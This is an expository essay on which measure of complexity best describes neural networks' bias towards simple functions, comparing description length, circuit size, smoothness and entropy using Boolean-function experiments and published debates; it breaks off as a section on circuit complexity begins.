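# Which measure of complexity describes the bias of neural networks, and whether the choice matters in practice

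## What a bias towards simple functions is, and how simplicity is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the network's error on a handful of examples. The final weights determine one rule for turning inputs into outputs. A large network can represent an enormous range of rules, including many that fit the training examples perfectly but are useless on anything else. Yet the rules that training finds tend to work on new data too.

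A popular explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of a network to represent or learn functions that are low on some measure of complexity. The term doesn't specify which measure. A function might count as simple because a short program or a small circuit computes it, or because its output changes slowly as the input changes. It may also be that no general-purpose measure fits, and that the only accurate one refers to the network's own weights. These measures agree on many functions, so their differences are easy to overlook.

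### Why the data leave the function open

Much of the exact work on this question concerns Boolean functions, which assign 0 or 1 to every string of $n$ bits. A function's truth table lists its outputs for all $2^n$ strings in order, so the table is itself a string of $2^n$ bits, and there are $2^{2^n}$ different functions. That is 256 functions for three bits, 65,536 for four, and about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ for seven.

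Suppose a learner sees the right output for five of the eight 3-bit inputs. Eight functions still fit, one for each way of filling in the three missing outputs. For any one of the missing inputs, four of these functions give 0 and four give 1, so picking a function at random predicts the output no better than tossing a coin. The same problem occurs at realistic sizes. With ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, there are $10^{10{,}000}$ ways to label the test images while getting every training image right, and a typical one is right on about a tenth of the test images.

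Classical learning theory deals with this by restricting the learner to a small family of functions. Few sets of twenty points lie on a straight line, so if a line passes through all twenty, that is some evidence that it will also pass near the next one. This argument barely applies to large networks, because they can fit almost any labelling. Something else has to favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. This is usually called inductive bias. In the blog post *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, the Oxford researcher Chris Mingard explains it as a mechanism that selects a function.

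In the 3-bit example, any of the eight remaining functions could be the true one, and averaged over all eight, every method of guessing is right exactly half the time. A bias towards simple functions helps only when the true function is also simple, and simple in the same sense. This is the basic reason to think the choice of measure could matter.

### From weights to functions

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, distinguishes the parameter space $\Theta$, which holds every possible setting of a network's weights, from the function space $\mathcal{F}$, which holds every function the network can express. The parameter-function map $F: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}$ takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. Many settings give the same function. For instance, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes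 the weights but not the function.

The prior over functions, $P(f)$, is the probability that a network with random weights computes $f$:

$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta \sim p}\,[F(\theta) = f],$$

where $p$ is the distribution that supplies the random weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define it in this way, for a network before any training. One can think of $P(f)$ as the volume that $f$ occupies in parameter space. The forum post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* illustrates this with images of four black or white pixels. There are 16 such images and so 65,536 functions, and one can imagine labelling each point of parameter space with the function that the network computes there. Nothing forces the labelled regions to be the same size.

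For a small enough network, the probability of each function can be worked out by hand. A commenter under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* took a network with two input bits $a$ and $b$ and no hidden layer, which outputs 1 when $xa + yb + z$ is positive, and let $x$, $y$ and $z$ range uniformly over a cube centred on zero. The function that always outputs 1 then has probability 13/48, OR has 2/48 and AND has 1/48. XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, has probability zero because this network cannot compute it. Reversing the sign of every weight turns "always 1" into "always 0", so these two constant functions are equally probable. Before any training, they together take up 26/48 of the cube, more than half, although they are only 2 of the 16 possible functions.

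OR is twice as probable as AND, though it is hard to see why either should count as more complex, since swapping 0 and 1 in both the inputs and the outputs turns each function into the other. The difference comes from how the inputs are coded. If the network receives −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, the two functions are equally probable. A complexity measure that treats 0 and 1 alike therefore cannot reproduce $P(f)$ exactly, and can at most get the large differences right.

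A bias towards simple functions usually means that for any two individual functions $f$ and $g$, if $f$ is less complex than $g$, then $P(f) > P(g)$. This does not imply that a random network will probably compute a simple function, because there may be vastly more complex functions than simple ones. For example, if the number of functions doubles with each extra unit of complexity while the probability of each one halves, every level of complexity is equally likely.

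### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Networks are biased towards simple functions" can answer at least three questions. One is which functions random weights express, which concerns $P(f)$ and involves no data.

What do trained weights express? Here the quantity of interest is $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$, the probability that SGD, run on a training set $S$, ends at the function $f$. Mingard and colleagues compare it with the probability that Bayesian inference would give if $P(f)$ were the prior. For functions that fit $S$ exactly this is

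$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit; for every other function it is zero. It is the distribution one would get by picking weights at random again and again and keeping only those that fit the data. SGD does nothing of the sort, and whether it arrives at similar functions is something only experiments can show.

How well a network generalises depends on the true function as well as on the network. A network with a strong bias towards slowly varying functions, both before and after training, can still generalise badly if the true function varies quickly. Good test results alone are not enough to identify which kind of simplicity produced them.

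### The measures

The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* gives the standard definition for a string, and applying it to a truth table gives

$$K(f) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = \text{the truth table of } f\,\},$$

where $U$ is a fixed universal computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. Changing the computer, or the programming language, changes $K$ by at most a constant. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general. Most functions have no description much shorter than their own truth table, and this follows from counting: there are so few short programs that fewer than one function in $2^c$ can have a description more than $c$ bits shorter than its table.

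Experimenters therefore use stand-ins, and a common one is Lempel-Ziv complexity. Read the truth table from the left and cut off a piece as soon as it forms a sequence that has not occurred earlier in the string (overlaps count as occurrences). The table 00010111, for example, breaks into 0, 001, 011 and a leftover 1. If $N_w(x)$ is the number of pieces in a string $x$ of length $N$, and $x'$ is the same string backwards, then one widely used version is

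$$C_{LZ}(x) = \log_2 N \cdot \frac{N_w(x) + N_w(x')}{2},$$

with the value $\log_2 N$ for the two constant strings. The measure picks up repetition. It does not pick up every regularity that a program could exploit: the output of a good pseudorandom generator comes from a short program and still breaks into about as many pieces as a random string.

Circuit size is the smallest number of logic gates that computes $f$:

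$$C_B(f) = \min\{\,\text{gates in } c : c \text{ uses only gates from } B \text{ and computes } f\,\}.$$

The set $B$ of permitted gates is part of the definition. DNF length is a related measure that allows only formulas in disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs such as "($a$ and $b$) or (not $c$)". It is the size of the shortest such formula for $f$, where size can be measured as the total number of times variables appear.

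Smoothness has several versions. For Boolean functions the most convenient is average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs:

$$AS(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_x \#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x \text{ with bit } i \text{ flipped})\,\}.$$

Fourier degree comes from writing the function as a polynomial. Code the bits and the output as −1 and +1. Every Boolean function is then a unique sum $f(x) = \sum_S \hat{f}(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i$ over sets $S$ of input bits, and the degree is the size of the largest set whose coefficient $\hat{f}(S)$ is not zero. The coefficients satisfy $\sum_S \hat{f}(S)^2 = 1$, so each squared coefficient is a share of the function's total weight, and

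$$AS(f) = \sum_S |S|\,\hat{f}(S)^2.$$

Average sensitivity is therefore the average degree, with each term counted by its weight.

For continuous inputs, the counterpart of degree is frequency, and a function is smooth if most of its Fourier weight lies at low frequencies. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) use a measure of this family in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*. Their measure, geometric complexity, is the squared size of the gradient, $\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2$, averaged over the data points. Smoothness also has a long history in approximation theory, which studies how well networks and other families of functions can represent a given target. *Systematic Neural Network Representations of Algorithms* (2025) departs from that tradition by looking for a function's structure in the algorithm that computes it.

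The crudest measure is entropy. If $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which $f$ outputs 1, then

$$H(f) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, however it arranges them.

Two other quantities belong to the network and its weights. The weight norm is $\|\theta\|^2 = \sum_i \theta_i^2$, which weight decay keeps small during training. To turn it into a measure of a function one takes the smallest norm at which the network computes $f$, and requires the output to clear some fixed margin, since otherwise one could shrink the final weights indefinitely without changing any answer. The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights do the same thing. Take a trained setting $\theta^*$ and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume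 of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its loss. For small $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. With one weight $w$ and loss $w^2$, the good region has width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With loss $w^4$ the valley is flatter and $\lambda = 1/4$. A lower $\lambda$ means that more settings of the weights are nearly as good, and in that sense the solution is simpler.

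### Four functions on three bits

The measures give different rankings even for functions of three bits, such as AND (all three bits are 1), "copy the first bit", majority (at least two bits are 1) and parity (the number of 1s is odd).

| | AND | Copy | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table, inputs 000 to 111 | 00000001 | 00001111 | 00010111 | 01101001 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
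| Fourier degree | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of Fourier weight at degree 3 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Gates, XOR allowed | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Gates, only AND, OR and NOT | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| DNF length (variable appearances) | 3 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Entropy | 0.54 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lempel-Ziv pieces, read forwards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The average sensitivity of AND is 6/8, because flipping any of the three bits changes the output at 111, flipping the single 0 changes it at 110, 101 and 011, and no flip changes it at the other four inputs. For parity, every flip changes the output at every input, so the average is 3.

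AND is the smoothest of the four functions by average sensitivity, but it has the same Fourier degree as parity, because degree depends only on whether a three-way term is present, regardless of its size. The three-way term carries a sixteenth of the weight in AND and a quarter in majority, which is $\frac{1}{2}(a + b + c - abc)$ in the −1 and +1 coding. Parity is just $abc$, so that term carries all the weight.

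Whether majority or parity is simpler depends on which gates are allowed. With XOR, parity of three bits takes two gates and majority takes four. Without XOR, each of parity's two gates becomes a small circuit such as "($a$ or $b$) and not ($a$ and $b$)", which brings its total to eight, while majority still takes four. If circuits can have any depth, replacing every XOR multiplies the size by at most four. For shallow formulas, the increase can be exponential. Parity on $n$ bits takes only $n-1$ XOR gates, but its shortest DNF has $2^{n-1}$ terms, each involving all $n$ bits.

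Kolmogorov complexity can't meaningfully compare functions of three bits, because the choice of programming language matters more than any difference between their eight-bit truth tables. Adding one input bit to parity doubles its truth table by appending a copy with 0s and 1s exchanged, which adds at most two Lempel-Ziv pieces. On 20 bits, parity therefore has at most a few dozen pieces, compared with roughly 50,000 for a random table, and a one-line program computes it. This makes parity one of the simplest functions by description length, even though its average sensitivity is 20, the highest possible and twice that of a typical random function.

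### Which measures imply which

A function with a small circuit also has a short description. Listing the type and two inputs of each gate in a circuit with $s$ gates takes about $2s\log_2(n+s)$ bits, plus a few more per gate, and a fixed program can compute the truth table from that list. But a function with a short description may still need a large circuit, because $K$ does not count running time. An example is the function whose truth table comes first in alphabetical order among the functions on $n$ bits that need the largest circuits. A short program could find it by brute force, given enough time, so its description is very short even though no function on $n$ bits needs a larger circuit.

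Smooth functions also have short descriptions, though sometimes only if small errors are allowed. If the Fourier degree is exactly $d$, the outputs on inputs with at most $d$ 1s determine the whole function, and for small $d$ these are a tiny part of the truth table. Low average sensitivity gives a weaker guarantee. By the formula above, at most a fraction $AS(f)/k$ of the weight can lie at degree $k$ or higher, so a low-degree polynomial approximates the function but may not match it everywhere. Listing the exceptions can require a long description. For example, if the constant function 0 is switched to 1 on a random 1% of inputs, its average sensitivity on 10 bits is only about 0.2, but an exact description takes around 8% of the length of the truth table, which still grows exponentially with $n$. Some functions with short descriptions, such as parity, are not smooth.

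Similarly, low entropy implies a shorter description, but not the reverse. A table with few 1s, or few 0s, takes about $2^n H(f)$ bits to describe, while "copy the first bit" has the maximum entropy and a trivial description. Small circuits and smoothness do not imply each other in general. Parity has a small circuit but maximal sensitivity, and the random 1% function has low sensitivity but, for large $n$, needs an enormous circuit.

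The bias is hard to identify by experiment because several of the hypotheses predict that networks will favour compressible functions. A network that favoured only smooth functions, for example, would still produce functions that compress well.

### The 2020 exchange

*Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, presented the work of Mingard, Valle-Pérez and their colleagues as a candidate theory of why networks generalise. One commenter objected that the relevant notion of "simple" was closer to smoothness than to low Kolmogorov complexity. On this view, a bias towards smooth functions would mainly help with interpolation (filling in values between known points) and would not necessarily help with other kinds of prediction.

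Another participant still thought that Kolmogorov complexity was relevant, and was asked what it added. Everyone agreed that smooth functions are somewhat compressible. The open question was whether networks also favour functions that are compressible in more general ways.

Skalse agreed that not every function with a short program occupies a large volume in parameter space, and said that ordinary fully connected networks handle the identity function and palindrome recognition badly. He noted that the identity function is also very smooth, so it does not clearly favour smoothness over program length as the measure. He called it "a very relevant question which complexity measure best describes the bias in neural networks", and thought it mattered for practical problems. Someone else in the thread suggested that a feed-forward network might fail to learn procedures that repeat the same step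 many times. A short program can express these with a loop, but a network without loops needs a large circuit because it has to lay out each repetition separately.

The argument continued under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, where a commenter called it extremely misleading to say that functions of low Kolmogorov complexity occupy larger volumes. Mingard accepted that Kolmogorov complexity was not the best measure here. He explained that he and his colleagues refer to it because of the Levin bound, a theorem that in their experiments seemed to describe the relation between probability and complexity quite well for several measures. The post's author then asked whether anyone had shown that one practical measure predicts the volumes better than others. The commenter doubted that the measure in use was special, and would not have been surprised if others did as well or better.

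## The case for description length

Description length has an advantage over the other measures because a general argument connects it to $P(f)$ using hardly any facts about neural networks. The argument uses the same idea as Morse code, which gives common letters short signals. If random weights produce some functions far more often than others, we can give the common functions short code words, which serve as short descriptions of them.

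### From a large volume to a short code

Suppose someone draws random weights and wants to tell a friend, in 0s and 1s, which function the network computes. A standard result in information theory guarantees a code in which the word for $f$ has length

$$\ell(f) = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the two-input network of the previous section, "always 1" has probability 13/48 and gets a word of 2 bits, while AND, with probability 1/48, gets 6.

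The friend needs the code book, but can rebuild it. Given the architecture, the number of input bits and the distribution of the random weights, a program can work out $P(f)$ for every function and assign the code words by a fixed rule. This would take absurdly long, but $K$ ignores running time. The rebuilding program followed by the code word for $f$ is therefore a description of $f$, and the shortest description cannot be longer than that:

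$$K(f) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)} + K(M) + K(n) + O(1).$$

Here $K(M)$ is the length of the shortest description of the parameter-function map together with its weight distribution, $n$ is the number of input bits, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $f$. Rearranging the inequality gives $P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+K(M)+K(n)+O(1)}$.

Since nobody can compute $K$ in general, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, work with a practical version:

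$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde{K}$ is a computable stand-in such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. For the slope $a$, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, suggest a rough estimate: take $\log_2$ of the number of functions the network can compute and divide by the largest complexity among them. A network that can compute all $2^{128}$ functions of seven bits, whose Lempel-Ziv complexities go up to about 179, would have $a \approx 0.7$. Each additional Lempel-Ziv piece adds 7 to the complexity of a 128-bit table, so it lowers the ceiling on $P(f)$ by a factor of about 30.

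### What the bound leaves open

The bound sets only an upper limit on a function's probability. It implies that a probable function has a short description, but a function with a short description may still be improbable. A network could give every seven-bit function the same probability, $2^{-128}$, without violating the bound, because no function needs a description much longer than its 128-bit truth table. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this. Their argument proves that a biased map must be biased towards simplicity, but not that a map has any bias.

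For random computer programs, the probability of an output also has a floor. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that if one feeds random bits to a universal computer, the probability of an output $x$ lies between $2^{-K(x)}$ and a constant multiple of $2^{-K(x)}$. The floor exists because the shortest program for $x$ has $K(x)$ bits, and random bits spell out that program with probability $2^{-K(x)}$. Network weights are not programs for a universal computer, so this argument does not apply to them. The functions one typically draws from a network will still have probabilities near the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, but simple functions can have probabilities far below it, provided their combined probability is small.

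Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, compare two functions of five bits whose truth tables repeat a block of four outputs eight times. The first repeats 0011, which copies the fourth input bit. The second repeats 1001, which outputs 1 when the last two bits agree. Both tables break into four Lempel-Ziv pieces, so they are equally complex by that measure. Yet the second function never appeared in $10^8$ random draws of the weights. After training on 16 of the 32 inputs, a network could predict the first function's outputs on the rest, but it generalised less well on the second function.

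The bound also requires that many settings of the weights give the same function, and that the map have a much shorter description than the functions in question. Small experiments may not meet the second condition. The truth table of a function with seven input bits has 128 bits, and a program that describes a ten-layer network and its weight distribution could easily need many of those bits, in which case the strict inequality would rule out very little. Mingard and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that the rigorous result covers only true Kolmogorov complexity and sufficiently complex functions. The bound works well for small systems and computable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody fully understands why, so the evidence there has to come from experiments.

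### Random networks on seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They drew up to $10^{10}$ random settings of the network's weights, recorded its output for each of the 128 possible inputs under each setting, and counted how often each function came up.

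The counts were extremely uneven. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the function at rank $r$ had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \,\ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

This formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, compared with about $3 \times 10^{-39}$ under a uniform choice. If the formula also holds for the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. That is an extrapolation, since $10^{10}$ draws can measure only the top ten or so orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference to the curve.

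All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, as the bound requires. When the same network was trained on part of a truth table, it made more errors on the rest as the target became more complex, and it failed to generalise on random targets. But $P(f)$ also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for $f$ and with two measures of sensitivity to the input. Valle Pérez and colleagues did not consider their choice of Lempel-Ziv complexity fundamental, and they left open which measure best captures the regularity of real problems.

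The group later pointed out another weakness in its experiment. Every network had roughly the same bias, so some other property of the networks could have produced the good generalisation, with the simplicity of the random functions as a side effect. To rule this out, one would have to vary the bias and see whether generalisation changes with it.

### Order, chaos and the strength of the bias

Networks with tanh units make this possible. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is almost a straight line near zero. The weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution whose spread is set by $\sigma_w$. In the ordered regime, where $\sigma_w$ is small, each layer shrinks the difference between two inputs, and after many layers their outputs are nearly the same. In the chaotic regime, where $\sigma_w$ is large, most units output values close to −1 or 1, and small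 differences grow from layer to layer until even similar inputs give unrelated outputs.

In the limit of infinite depth, the boundary lies at $\sigma_w = 1$. In a finite network the change is gradual, and with ten layers the bias only starts to weaken appreciably at about $\sigma_w = 1.5$, according to the replies to reviewers in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Communications* published with the paper. In the chaotic regime, as $\sigma_w$ grows without limit in a network of infinite width and depth, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin tosses, so every function has the same probability and the simplicity bias disappears. ReLU networks do not behave like this. Without threshold terms, multiplying all their weights by a positive number only rescales the output, which leaves the function unchanged.

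Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the bias this way in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), the journal version of the 2023 preprint. Their main network had seven input bits and ten layers of 40 tanh units, with $\sigma_w$ set to values from 1 to 8. They trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random is wrong on half the test inputs on average.

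On simple targets the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ generalised well and the one with $\sigma_w = 8$ did significantly worse. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex ones both did badly. As expected, the most common function learned at $\sigma_w = 1$ was usually simpler than the target, while the functions learned at $\sigma_w = 8$ were usually more complex. In a related test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 runs, the $\sigma_w = 1$ network never found a solution with a Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70, and the $\sigma_w = 8$ network never found one below it.

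It is surprising that the second network does so badly, because it still has a large bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at $\sigma_w = 8$ the simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the average is only $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so even these functions would come up about once in $3 \times 10^{13}$ draws. The number of functions at complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, and a bias has to keep pace with that growth. If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-\alpha K(f)}$, the total probability of all functions at complexity $K$ goes as

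$$P(K) \propto 2^{K} \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, probability is spread evenly over levels of complexity, as described in the previous section. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a level 100 bits higher is about a million times as likely. The measured $P(K)$ was nearly flat at $\sigma_w = 1$ and rose steeply towards complex functions at $\sigma_w = 8$.

The researchers also used this prior to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs fits all $m$ random training examples with probability of about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If it is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, it fits all of 64 examples about once in 850 attempts. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied it by $P(K)$. The result matched the main features of the distribution of complexities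 that trained networks reached, for both values of $\sigma_w$. A later section discusses how far training follows the prior.

Another comparison put a hard limit on the complexity of the functions a learner could choose. A learner that chose at random among all the fitting functions within the limit did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, its error grew in proportion to the limit. For the network with $\sigma_w = 1$, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference, because the network hardly ever chose the more complex functions this allowed.

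These results are much better evidence than the 2018 correlation, because the experimenters changed the bias and generalisation changed with it. They are weaker evidence for description length in particular, because chaos in this sense is sensitivity to small changes in the input, so a larger $\sigma_w$ makes the random functions less smooth as well as less compressible. In the preprint, Mingard and colleagues also replaced Lempel-Ziv complexity with entropy, and then with the size of the shortest normal-form formula, and the two networks differed in the same way.

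The coding argument does not predict the difference between the networks either. Their descriptions are identical except for the value of $\sigma_w$, which takes a few bits to state, so the strict bound is almost the same for both. Whether a network generalises depends on how closely its prior follows the upper bound, which the argument does not determine.

### How much of the bias is low entropy

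Lopsided functions, which give the same output on nearly every input, have low entropy and therefore shorter descriptions. A network that favoured only lopsidedness would thus seem to favour short descriptions. Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that the simplest networks do favour lopsided functions.

Their theorem concerns a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, whose output is 1 when the weighted sum of its $n$ input bits is positive. There is no threshold term, and flipping the sign of any weight must leave the probability distribution of the weights unchanged. Let $T$ be the number of inputs on which the perceptron outputs 1. Then

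$$P(T = t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, 2^n - 1.$$

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first, then their signs. All $2^n$ combinations of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different value of $T$. For example, suppose there are two input bits and the first weight is larger in size. The output is then 1 on three inputs (01, 10 and 11) if both weights are positive, on two if only the first is positive, on one if only the second is positive, and on none if neither is positive.

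A perceptron with seven inputs thus has a probability of 11/128, about 9%, of outputting 1 on ten or fewer inputs. For a function drawn uniformly from all $2^{128}$ possible functions, that probability is below $10^{-24}$. Only one function has $t = 0$, so it has probability 1/128. The perceptron can compute seven functions with $t = 1$, which average 1/896 each. Each value of $t$ near the middle of the range has far more functions, so their average probability is lower still. Mingard and colleagues also show that a function with $t$ ones has a Boolean formula with fewer than $2n \min(t, 2^n - t)$ connectives, so low entropy guarantees a small formula. Unlike the coding argument, this analysis proves that a bias exists. The group also showed that, in networks with infinitely wide layers, each additional ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards low entropy.

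Low entropy probably accounts for a good part of the 2018 and 2025 results. To obtain targets of varied complexity, the experimenters shuffled strings with a chosen number of 1s. Mingard and colleagues note in the preprint that this method strongly favours targets with low entropy. A target made this way can be simple just because it is almost always 0, and a learner that always answers 0 would then do well. For some further tests, they therefore built targets by repeating a short random block, which gives low Lempel-Ziv complexity without low entropy.

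Entropy doesn't fully explain the bias, though. Among the functions a seven-input perceptron can compute, the most probable ones with 64 ones are more probable than the most probable ones with 47 ones. If only entropy mattered, we would expect the opposite, since entropy is highest when 64 of the 128 outputs are ones. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to very simple functions such as 0101…, which copies the last bit and has exactly 64 ones. So there is a further bias toward simple functions among those of equal entropy, but it is less robust. The theorem holds for any symmetric weight distribution, whereas the further bias was weaker for uniformly distributed weights than for Gaussian ones.

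Lempel-Ziv complexity does not fully account for what remains either. The two five-bit functions described earlier, one that copies the fourth bit and one that checks whether the last two bits agree, have the same entropy and the same Lempel-Ziv complexity, but the network still handled them differently.

### The order of the inputs

The Lempel-Ziv complexity of a function depends on the order in which its truth table lists the inputs. The experiments use binary counting order: 000, 001, 010 and so on. In this order, as the previous section showed, the truth table for copying the first of three bits has three pieces and the one for majority has four. One could instead list the inputs by how many 1s they contain: 000, then 001, 010, 100, then 011, 101, 110, and finally 111. Each function then has the string that the other had in counting order, so majority becomes the simpler function.

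Mingard and colleagues reply that a much more complex ordering would misrepresent the data, because specifying it takes extra bits. This argument rules out a random ordering, which could make almost any function look complex, but it doesn't settle the choice between orderings that are both easy to describe. For true Kolmogorov complexity, that choice changes $K$ by at most a small constant, but the differences in $K$ between simple functions are also small.

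The effect appears even when the inputs are listed in counting order. All input bits are equivalent in a fully connected network with independent, identically distributed random weights, so copying the first bit and copying the second have the same probability. On seven bits, however, the first function has a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 21 and the second 28. With a slope of 0.7, the upper bound on the first function's probability is therefore about 30 times as high as the bound on the second's. An error of that size hardly matters when probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but it does matter for predicting which of two simple rules a network is more likely to compute.

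### Is the argument too general, and the setting too small?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the argument fits almost any learning algorithm. The derivation supports his objection, since the only property of networks it uses is that their map from weights to functions is simple and redundant. Valle Pérez and colleagues themselves expect their approach to apply to other methods with simple maps, and the bound already described systems as different as RNA folding and a model of option prices. In the 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues count this generality among the bound's limitations. The bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures that matter in practice.

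Generality is less of a problem here because Mingard and colleagues ask only why large models generalise at all, not why one good model does better than another. Other methods that can fit almost any data, such as kernel methods, also generalise well, so an explanation that covered networks alone would be too narrow. This answer is fair but incomplete, because an argument that also holds for a learner with no bias cannot by itself explain why networks succeed. In the 2025 paper, the explanation comes from the measured strength of the bias.

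Another commenter objected that turning real-valued inputs into bits discards the distances between them. In binary, 63 and 64 are 0111111 and 1000000, which differ in every digit although the numbers are neighbours. The Boolean experiments avoid part of this problem because their inputs are already bits, and the natural distance between two inputs is the number of bits in which they differ. The network's calculations reflect that distance, but Lempel-Ziv complexity depends instead on the order of rows in the truth table, where 0111111 and 1000000 are adjacent.

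Mingard and colleagues describe the restriction to discrete functions as a trade-off that lets them examine the whole space of functions, which is much harder for continuous ones. For images, they switched to the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of inputs that have a nearby input the network labels differently. This ratio measures how densely the decision boundaries are packed, so it is closer to smoothness than to program length.

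The referees for *Nature Communications* argued mainly about whether the experiments were realistic. In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 2 called seven Boolean variables and ten layers of 40 units "extremely unrealistic" and recommended rejection twice. The authors compared their network to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of magnetism that physicists use because it keeps the essential behaviour. They also replied that a network with $2^{128}$ available functions can overfit as badly as a large one, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave similar results. They added a test with 128 input bits, in which an ordinary network generalised on simple functions but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger $\sigma_w$ generalised on neither.

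Referee 3 supported the toy setting and asked for statistical tests of the match between predicted and trained distributions, which the authors supplied. Referee 4 made the more substantial point that very wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, and theorists can already calculate when those generalise. The target has to be a combination of a few patterns that the kernel favours. The authors answered that these calculations give the size of the error but don't explain why the favoured patterns suit the target. Referee 4 accepted this and recommended publication. None of the three referees asked whether another complexity measure would describe the bias better.

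### Which language counts

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of universal computer or programming language. So does Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity between this method and neural networks, since both keep all hypotheses available and favour simple ones exponentially. They add that a network cannot reproduce Solomonoff's prior, because the prior is uncomputable.

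Description length depends on the choice of computer, and a suitable choice can make any given string as simple as one likes. The usual defence is that the choice stops mattering as the data grow without limit. Two philosophers have criticised this defence. Tom Sterkenburg argues that it amounts to little more than assuming that the source of the data is computable, which does not justify a preference for simplicity. Sven Neth argues that it does not hold for computable approximations, which are all that anyone can use in practice.

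A similar criticism applies to description length, which depends on the language used. Experiments on a few bits are far from the limit in which the language stops mattering, and they use a computable stand-in. If any language were allowed, one could choose a language with a code book that gives shorter codes to functions with higher $P(f)$. The description length of $f$ would then be about $\log_2(1/P(f))$, and the network would favour short descriptions by construction. But another architecture would need another language, and we would learn nothing from the match that was not already in $P(f)$. For description length to make a prediction, someone has to fix the language before looking at the network. Lempel-Ziv complexity in counting order meets this condition and captures the broad trend, but it gives the same value to a function that the network learns easily and one that never appeared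 in $10^8$ random draws.

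## The case for circuit and formula size

One way to fix the language in advance is to base it on how the network computes. As a participant in the 2020 exchange noted, a feed-forward network has no loops, so each repetition of a step needs its own part of the network. Suppose a function applies a rule to a string 1,000 times, each time updating every bit based on that bit and its two neighbours. Raising the number of repetitions to 1,000,000 adds about ten bits to the function's program. Unless someone finds a shortcut, a circuit for the new function needs 1,000 times as many gates, and a feed-forward network needs about 1,000 times as many layers. For such a network, it seems natural to measure a function's simplicity by the amount of computation it takes rather than by the length of its program.

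### Skalse's conjecture

Experiments by Skalse's group had left open which complexity measure describes the bias of neural networks. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse wrote that he expected fully connected networks to favour "functions with low Boolean circuit complexity, or something very close to that", though this still had to be verified. He thought that similar results for other architectures would make it easier to predict what a network will learn.

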